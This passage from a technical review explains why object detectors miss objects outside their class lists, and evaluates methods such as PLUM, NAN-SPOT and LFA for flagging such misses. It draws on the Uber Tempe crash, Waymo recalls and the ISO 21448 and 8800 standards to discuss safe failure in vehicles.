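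Suppose the old average raises a vase's "bowl" score by 0.6, and the word "vase" on its own would lower it by 0.2. If "vase" takes half of the attention, the combined effect is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. With an unrelated word that took the same share but raised the score by 0.4, the effect would be 0.5. The formula is exact only for a single step with everything else fixed, but a prediction based on it tracked the measured score changes in Grounding DINO with a rank correlation of 0.94.

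Shortening the list changed AP by less than half a point in OWLv2 and two other detectors whose image processing doesn't depend on the text. But in a smaller test, removing an object's name from the list still raised the chance of a takeover by 24.7 percentage points in OWLv2, close to the 27.9 points in Grounding DINO. Removing the name didn't change how OWLv2 processed the image, so the increase presumably arose because the correct name no longer competed for the box.

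A detector with fewer takeovers also doesn't necessarily report more objects. Since it can't give the extra names as answers, the vase goes from having a wrongly labelled box to having no box, which is worse for a robot that must avoid it.

How well a detector finds a named object can depend on the other names in the list. Kim and colleagues searched forest images for people, listing "person" either alone or with other names. GLIP, a fusion-based detector, had an average precision (AP) of 48.6 for people when the list contained only "person", and between 55.8 and 58.7 when it also contained one kind of belonging. On average, adding a name recovered 55% of the people GLIP had missed. OWLv2's AP was 58.0 with every list.

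Most of these pictures contained people and no separate belongings, so the presence of the added objects can't explain GLIP's gain. GLIP may have gained because its training text seldom consisted of a single name. The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. The researchers always fine-tuned with the full list of six names, and GLIP's AP for people rose from 56.8 to 67.9 with that list, but only from 48.6 to 50.2 with "person" alone.

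A longer list of object names can make detection worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that writes its boxes as text, fell from 37.5 to 28.3 when it was given all 80 names, even though only eight were allowed as answers. The extra names slightly helped the model process the image but interfered much more when it wrote the answer.

### Different words for the same object

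A user can name the right object and still choose a word that works badly. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, another study from November 2026, tested equivalent wordings such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle" for 30 classes each from COCO and LVIS. For each class, they compared AP with the best and the worst wording at an IoU of 0.5, then averaged the results:

| Detector | COCO, average wording | COCO, gap between best and worst | LVIS, average wording | LVIS, gap between best and worst |
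|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 75.2 | 23.4 | 51.6 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 19.8 | 39.8 | 12.2 |
| OWLv2 | 78.7 | 5.4 | 71.6 | 5.1 |
| YOLO-World | 75.8 | 6.6 | 49.7 | 13.0 |

OWLv2 is similar in design to its predecessor, OWL-ViT, but was trained on far more machine-labelled images. Its gap is less than half as large on both datasets. This suggests that broader training makes a detector less sensitive to wording, although the two versions tested also differ in how finely they divide the image.

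The wording of a query often changes a detection's confidence score more than its box. OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person for "human" and "person", but scored it 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person", so a threshold of 0.1 kept only the "person" detection. Thakur and Singhal searched for each class only in pictures that contained it, so their main results don't show whether some wordings also cause more false alarms.

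Fine-tuning can narrow the range of words a detector responds to well. After Kim and colleagues adapted Grounding DINO to forest images using the word "person", its average precision (AP) for people was 64.3 with that word. With "missing person", AP fell from 53.7 before the adaptation to 39.3 after it.

### A smaller gap or a different one

Detectors trained at larger scale seem to be missing fewer objects in photographs of everyday things. In Carion and colleagues' tests on LVIS, SAM 3 had an average precision (AP) of 53.6, compared with 20.5 for a small version of Grounding DINO. *VL-DINO* (June 2026) reports an AP of 41.8 on LVIS's rare classes for its largest version. Small, fast detectors have improved as well. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) reports an AP of 40.6 on LVIS for YOLOE-26, and 24.7 for a version with only 3.9 million parameters.

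Results on Roboflow100-VL support the other reading, that scale moves the gap to rarer concepts. SAM 3 scored 15.2 zero-shot, slightly below the small Grounding DINO's 15.7, despite its very large lead on LVIS. With ten examples per class, SAM 3 was ahead by only 36.5 to 33.7. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images. The takeover results support the same reading for names, since LLMDet beats Grounding DINO on rare classes but had more takeovers when names were missing. Broader data also didn't remove the effect of unusual neighbours on Grounding DINO.

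The two readings are compatible because they concern different objects. The evidence doesn't include a test on truly unknown objects, because it is hard to remove every picture of an object such as a sheep from billions of web pictures. Also, under most of these scores, a detection counts only if the object is named correctly, so the scores don't show how often a detector drew no box at all.

Newer systems can rely less on the user's list by generating names themselves. *VL-SAM-V3* (May 2026) reports an AP of 49.9 on LVIS when the language model Qwen3-VL generates names for each picture and SAM 3 searches for those objects. Adding a memory of example images raised the AP to 51.7. These scores are a few points below SAM 3's result with the dataset's own names, though the tests may not cover the same images. But if the language model doesn't name a wheelbarrow in the picture, SAM 3 won't search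 for it, just as if a user had left it off the list.

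## What the findings imply for detectors that fail safely

No class list covers every object, so developers have to plan for the ones their detector will miss. A system fails safely if it flags a possible miss and responds with an action that does little harm, such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person. Misses are hard to flag because they leave no trace in the detector's output. If a detector misses a mattress on an otherwise clear road, it returns the same empty list of boxes as it would if the mattress weren't there.

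### From a perception error to a collision

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of how the software interpreted her:

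| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

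The car's sensors picked up the woman when she was about 108 metres away, judging by the recorded speeds, and the software tracked her until the impact, so this miss differed from those in which an object gets no box. But the software discarded her earlier positions every time her label changed, so it kept failing to work out that she was crossing the road. It also assumed that unknown objects stand still, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

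When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop. The software also delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the operator in the driving seat to step in, but she was looking down. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

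Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. An "unknown" label therefore protects people only if the rest of the system responds to it cautiously.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has reported several less serious failures to the US road safety regulator. It recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). The regulator had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them. The cars may have missed some of the chains altogether, but the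 filing doesn't separate these cases from the others.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, in some cases because the software failed to recognise the zone. On May 18, 2026, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's update improves recognition and makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down in this situation is an example of failing safely, because the car doesn't have to be certain that it is in a construction zone before it acts.

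Slowing down isn't always enough. In the incident that led to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into the flooded section. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars may drive if flooding is likely. This restriction works even if a car would not have detected the water.

Official records rarely include information about training data. Waymo entered "not reported" as the cause in the filing on gates and chains, and left that field blank in the other two filings. In the Tempe case, the NTSB attributed the wrong labels to the system's design, which didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. These records show the harm that perception errors can do, but they aren't enough to establish that gaps in the training data caused those errors.

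### An object without a box has no score

Many methods for handling unknown objects give each of the detector's boxes an uncertainty score. Such a score may reveal that a box labelled "dog" contains a wheelbarrow. But if the detector drew no box around the wheelbarrow, even a perfect scoring method would give no warning, because there would be no box to score.

The usual test for these methods hides the problem because it leaves out pictures in which the detector draws no boxes. It measures AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen box from a picture of known objects is scored as more familiar than one from a picture without known objects. A value of 50% is no better than guessing. Montoya and colleagues report that retraining Faster R-CNN with artificial examples of unfamiliar objects lowered the share of pictures without boxes only from 59% to 54% in one test.

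Current methods of scoring boxes work well within this limit. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, a study from November 2026, introduced PLUM, which needs no retraining. PLUM takes the backbone's features inside a box and measures how far they are from the average features of each known class. It then ranks this distance among those of reference boxes that are about the same size and that also do, or don't, touch the edge of the picture. If *n* is the number of reference boxes and *k* of them look at least as unfamiliar, the rank is

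*u* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1).

If one of 999 reference boxes looks at least as unfamiliar as the new box, *u* is 2/1,000 = 0.002. A giraffe that Faster R-CNN had labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96 received this *u*, while a real horse received a *u* of 0.92. A developer who flags every box with *u* below 0.05 should wrongly flag about 5% of known objects.

Comparing boxes with others of similar size and position makes the false alarm rate more even. When Lee and colleagues compared all boxes with one another on BDD100K, the share of known objects wrongly flagged ranged from 0 to 36.6% across box sizes and positions. With PLUM, it ranged from 2.6 to 5.8%.

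PLUM's AUROC was between 91.5 and 97.5% in four tests. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the boxes from pictures of known objects, it failed to flag between 14 and 44% of the boxes from the other pictures. The result for the VOC-trained detector on Open Images probably overstates how well PLUM recognises unfamiliar objects, because PLUM could partly distinguish the two collections using only patches of background (AUROC 73.5%).

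The study also found that the average AUROC on VOC was 93.0% with features from the end of the backbone but only 65.0% with features from the last layer before the classifier's output. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to training, which doesn't reward the later layers for preserving details that set unknown objects apart. Any safeguard that uses only the detector's final scores has to work without those details.

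A detector may also produce several overlapping boxes for one object and label some "unknown" and others as a known class. *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) groups boxes that overlap with an IoU of at least 0.6. A separate image network classifies the whole region as containing a known object or not, and the method deletes boxes whose labels conflict with that result. Together with a change in training, this raised AP on unknown birds from 27.0 to 40.5 and on unknown traffic signs from 9.9 to 13.0.

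The grouping step adds no boxes, and it can remove correct ones. If the image network mistakes an unknown object for a known one, the method deletes the "unknown" box. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that when evidence is weak, the method can delete too much and miss an object. A car would be safer if it kept one box and treated the label as uncertain.

### Recovering boxes the detector discarded

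A detector considers many more boxes than it outputs, and some of the discarded ones may fit unknown objects. NAN-SPOT, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on COCO-Open in May 2026, searches the candidates of an already trained Deformable DETR. It uses a quantity called the negative-aware norm (NAN), calculated from the list of numbers **z** that the detector's last hidden layer produces for each candidate:

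NAN(**z**) = (sum of the absolute values in **z**) / (number of positive values in **z**).

For the list (3, −1, 2, 0), the absolute values sum to 6 and two values are positive, so the NAN is 6/2 = 3. For (1, 1, 2, 2), the absolute values also sum to 6, but all four values are positive, so the NAN is 6/4 = 1.5. Candidates on objects tend to have higher NANs than those on background, even if the detector has never learned the object's class.

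The NAN is also high for small fragments and for boxes along the edge of the picture. NAN-SPOT therefore feeds the NAN, the class confidence, and the box's size and position into a small program that estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. A box with a low class confidence but a high estimate becomes an "unknown" detection. Training this program takes about a minute, compared with at least 140 hours of computing for the rival methods.

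NAN-SPOT still missed most of the unknown objects in COCO-Open, and the new quantity raised unknown recall only from 37.4 to 39.2%. NAN-SPOT also needs a few hundred pictures in which people have labelled unknown objects, and it may do worse on objects that resemble none of those. But unlike PLUM, it can give a box to an object that would otherwise have none.

Miller and colleagues suggest a simpler warning for Faster R-CNN, in which the system raises an alarm if a region has a high objectness score but no detection. They didn't test it. The detector trained on 20 classes gives the idea some support, because it had a well-placed candidate box on two thirds of the unknown objects. However, Faster R-CNN had no fitting proposal for about a fifth of the known objects it missed on COCO, and an unknown object's proposal may score too low to raise the alarm.

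Miller and colleagues also describe warning systems that look for disagreement between successive video frames or between two cameras. If a detector boxes a cyclist in three frames but not in the fourth, the system can treat the fourth as a probable miss. Such comparisons don't help with a mattress that the detector misses in every frame from both cameras.

### Predicting that the detector missed something

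A monitor can instead examine the whole picture and estimate whether the detector has missed anything in it. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, June 2026) describes one that takes features from four stages of the detector's backbone and averages each set over the picture. A small transformer then combines them into a single prediction. To train the monitor, Keser and Knoll ran the detector on pictures it had not been trained on, compared its boxes with those drawn by humans, and marked each picture according to whether the detector had missed a labelled object.

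| Detector | Dataset | AUROC | Pictures with a miss that the monitor overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | KITTI | 91.2% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 84.2% | 19.9% |
| DETR | BDD100K | 80.5% | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 71.6% | 3.1% |

AUROC here measures how well a monitor separates pictures with a miss from those without. The monitor in the last row overlooked the fewest misses but had the lowest AUROC, which suggests it raised the alarm very often. If its F1 score of 0.81 refers to the pictures with misses, about three in ten of its alarms were false. On KITTI, a simpler monitor that read only the last stage of the backbone overlooked just 6.0% of the pictures in which DETR missed something, so the new design isn't better at every threshold.

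The more serious limitation is the monitor's training data, in which every recorded miss was a vehicle or a person. If the detector overlooked an unlabelled mattress, the picture counted as having no miss, so training taught the monitor not to raise an alarm. The missing labels that lead the detector to ignore mattresses can therefore lead the monitor to ignore them too. The monitor also relies on the detector's backbone, so it can't respond to an object that the backbone's features no longer represent.

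Keser and Knoll found that some of the monitor's apparent false alarms occurred in KITTI pictures with unlabelled objects, such as a bicycle. The detector had boxed that bicycle, so this doesn't show that the monitor can detect unknown objects that the detector misses. A direct test would exclude mattresses from the training of both the monitor and the detector, then count how often the monitor raises an alarm when the detector misses a mattress.

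### Sensing obstacles without a class list

Software can use lidar's distance measurements to find anything that stands up from the road. This includes objects that nobody has labeled in training data, such as a mattress, because they still reflect laser light. CODA used a similar method to search driving data for unusual obstacles.

Lidar has weaknesses too. A chain across a driveway is thin, so few pulses may hit it, and a piece of cardboard can look as solid as a concrete block. Software that sorts lidar measurements into a list of known classes can also fail on objects outside that list. In Tempe, the lidar detected the woman 5.2 seconds before the impact, but the rule for objects labelled "other" allowed the car to continue. A car benefits from class-free sensing only if its planning software can brake for an obstacle that fits no known class.

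### When the detector and its monitor fail together

Suppose a detector misses 30% of objects and a monitor catches 60% of the misses. Of 1,000 objects, the detector misses 300 and the monitor catches 180 of those. The remaining 120, or 12% of all objects, are silent misses, for which the system gives neither a box nor an alarm.

This calculation assumes that the monitor does as well on the misses it meets in use as it did in testing. If developers measured the 60% on cars and people, it may not apply to mattresses. Let *m* be the detector's miss rate, *c* the share of ordinary misses that the monitor catches, and *s* the share of misses that involve objects neither of them can notice, because both learned from the same data. The share of silent misses is then

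*R* = *m*[1 − *c*(1 − *s*)].

With *m* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.6, the results are:

| Share of misses in the common blind spot (*s*) | Misses the monitor catches | Silent misses, as a share of all objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 12% |
| 25% | 45% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 21% |
| 75% | 15% | 25.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% |

If half of the misses fall in the shared blind spot, the monitor is only half as useful as the test suggested. A second monitor trained on the same labels would help little because it would have the same blind spot. Even if it caught 60% of the ordinary misses that the first one let through, silent misses would fall only from 21% to 17.4%. If a lidar system instead caught 60% of all the objects that the first monitor let through, including the unfamiliar ones, silent misses would fall to 8.4%.

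A safeguard therefore adds most if it fails for different reasons from the detector. It could, for example, use a different sensor or different training labels. Changing only the monitor's architecture may help much less.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that raises an alarm all the time catches every miss, but a car that stopped at each alarm would never move. When dangerous misses are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a monitor checks ten frames per second and raises a false alarm in 1% of them, or 360 times per hour. If one frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous miss and the monitor catches 60% of those, it also raises about two correct alarms per hour, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

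The same arithmetic applies to scoring boxes. One of PLUM's tests on BDD100K had 206,339 boxes from ordinary driving pictures and 2,382 from pictures without any known objects. A threshold that flags 5% of the first group produces about 10,300 false flags. It also flags about 76% of the second group, or 1,800 boxes, so roughly 85% of all the flags are false. The mix on a real road would be different, but known objects would probably still greatly outnumber unknown ones.

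Requiring an alarm to last for several frames removes some false alarms but delays real ones. Waiting for three more frames at ten frames per second takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 44 mph travels about 6 metres. During Uber's one-second delay, the car travelled about 19 metres. Waiting also removes fewer false alarms than one might expect, because successive frames look alike, and a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame may do so in ten in a row.

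A better compromise is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak warning might make the car ease off the accelerator and check again, while an obstacle that lidar detects straight ahead would justify hard braking. A false alarm then usually causes only a short delay. Developers can set a much lower threshold for a warehouse robot than for a car on a freeway, because the robot can stop without anyone running into it from behind.

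### Choosing data for a safer detector

When choosing classes to add, developers should consider how much harm a miss would do and whether training on existing classes already helps the detector find the new one. The search for prototypical classes suggests that adding another kind of car would help little. A chain, however, is thin and mostly gaps, so a detector probably learns little about chains from boxes around cars and people. Objects that both the detector and the monitor miss should have priority, because nothing else in the system will detect them.

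Developers also have to decide which unlabelled regions training should treat as background. They can keep plain road, sky and walls as negative examples and leave out regions that may contain an object, which is a compromise between penalising everything outside the boxes and OLN-style training. In driving data, lidar could help find such regions. If it shows an obstacle where nobody drew a box, developers can exclude that region from the background loss or send it to an annotator. Labelling the most dangerous objects is still worthwhile, because excluding a region gives the detector no new examples.

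Before release, developers should test the whole system on classes kept out of the detector's training, the monitor's training and the choice of thresholds. An object should count as a silent miss if it receives no well-placed box with any label and sets off no alarm. The test images need labels as complete as COCO-Open's, and developers should report results for known unknowns and true unknowns separately. They should also check the detector's proposal coverage on held-out classes after each fine-tuning.

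Pretrained components make it difficult to keep a class out of the training data completely. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv3, the image network in their method, may have learned from pictures of the birds they treat as unknown. When they replaced it with the older ResNet-50, average AP on unknown birds fell from 40.5 to 36.1. The drop could come from less exposure to those birds or from a weaker network.

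The test also has to be large enough. If a system has no silent misses among *n* independent objects, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its silent miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 objects without a silent miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These objects must be independent, so ten frames of the same mattress don't count as ten. The result applies only to objects like those in the test, so the held-out classes should include some that look very different from anything in the training data.

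### What the safety standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization apply to these problems in road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but still misses a mattress. Under the standard, developers should identify the conditions that can trigger such failures, reduce the risk from known dangerous situations, and search for unknown ones. They must then argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new problems once the vehicles are on the road.

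ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers should derive safety requirements for the AI system and for its training and test data, and check that the datasets meet them. It also calls for monitoring while the system is running, as Keser and Knoll point out.

Neither document sets a minimum recall for unknown objects or prescribes a list of classes. A developer could run a monitor such as LFA and still have no evidence about mattresses, because the monitor learned only from missed vehicles and people. A test on held-out classes would provide some of that evidence, but the developer has to choose the classes and justify the miss rate it accepts.
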